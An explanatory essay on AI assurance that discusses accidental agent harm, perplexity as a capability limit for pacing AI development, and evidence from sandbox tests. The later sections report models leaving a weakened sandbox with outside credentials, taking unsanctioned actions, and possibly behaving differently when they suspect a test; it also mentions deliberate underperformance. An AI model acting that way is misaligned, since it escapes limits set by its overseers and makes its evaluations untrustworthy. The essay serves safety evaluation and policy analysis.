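Some harm doesn't require an attack. An agent that misreads a ticket may ship an update that locks every door in a hospital. It would do this with its normal permissions, so a red team looking for hostile strategies could easily miss the case. A lower capability level may even mean more risk here, because a less capable agent is more likely to make the mistake. Some barriers help whatever the cause. The company can try each update on ten units before sending it to ten thousand, and keep a mechanical key that works when the software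 doesn't. But no barrier can stop all the harm that comes through the work the company asked for without also stopping the work. For this, the company needs ordinary product testing, as it would with a human programmer.

### Perplexity as an index of capability

Anyone who ties assurance to capability has to choose a measure of capability. In November 2026, Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

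Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means it was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity is 1.39. Researchers also call it the pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Lower is better.

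OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki's post gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these values are natural logarithms of perplexity, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

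The measure has continued to track progress while benchmarks such as MMLU topped out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is a definite number. It is also taken before the model is trained to pursue tasks, so the model is probably less able to underperform on purpose. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

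Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for such things as solving problems and writing working code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models:

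| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining.

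Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as for the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

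Kaplan also argues that a company could make its model's loss look worse while barely harming the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because the formula takes the logarithm of a zero probability. Subtler versions would be harder to spot. If a company trained its model to give the right token a thousandth of its proper probability in one case out of a hundred, perhaps in some rare kind of comment, the log-perplexity would rise by 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07. A model at 0.69 would then score 0.76, and its users might hardly notice the difference. Auditors who could read the training data and code would probably catch crude tricks, but people would disagree about what counts as one.

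The third drawback is that a limit on capability could produce models that are more inclined to misbehave. If the limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is the riskier stage for misalignment. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

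Kaplan works for a competitor, but the objections don't depend on that. Pachocki acknowledges in the post that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and never proposed using it alone. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even an imperfect limit because they think delay is valuable and the rules can improve. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and then progress very quickly if the limit were relaxed or broken.

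Perplexity is easier to defend as a speed limit than as a level of assurance. A RAND security level describes an attacker with a certain staff and budget, whom a tester can try to imitate, but a log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't show which safeguards the model can defeat. Pachocki lists this distance from practical tests as a caveat, and OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be or who would check it. Kaplan would add three measures: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful of these for the capability argument because it compares the model directly with a safeguard.

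### What evidence of propensity still adds

Once a model can get past the safeguards around it, the capability argument gives no further protection, and the owner has to ask how often the model will try. Anthropic tested this in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from everything outside it. Pogorelec reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside. The last column gives its score for rediscovering 1,829 known software flaws, where there is one:

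| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox | Known flaws rediscovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |

Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5 at finding flaws but left the sandbox about as often. Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line, left it more than twelve times as often. A capability level would not have shown this difference, and might have led an owner to trust the older model more.

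The difference matters whenever safeguards are good but imperfect. Suppose a company's agents face 100,000 situations a year like those in the test, and its other safeguards stop 999 attempts in 1,000. At Mythos 5's rate, the agents would make 39,000 attempts and 39 would get through, compared with 3,100 attempts and about three getting through at Mythos 5.2's rate.

But that calculation assumes conditions like those in the test, and the percentages depend on how Anthropic weakened the sandbox and how much a model stood to gain by leaving it. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of AISI's runs, which used different conditions and a different definition. Neither 39% nor 21% is its rate in a customer's office, where most tasks offer no reason to break a rule. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes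 its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from Mythos 5.2 recognising the test.

Low rates of misbehaviour are also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one task in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 independent tests without a lapse. Variations on one scenario do not count as independent tests, and a model with a fault that appears only under rare conditions could pass all 300,000.

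Bad results are easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes the possibility that the situation is simulated. A model that attacks people because it wrongly classifies them as not real could do the same to a customer.

The maker of the door unit could learn more by testing the agent on a copy of its own update server than from a published percentage. It could give the agent its usual permissions and ordinary maintenance jobs, some with a forbidden shortcut, and count how often the agent takes the shortcut. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model, its tools or its permissions changed.
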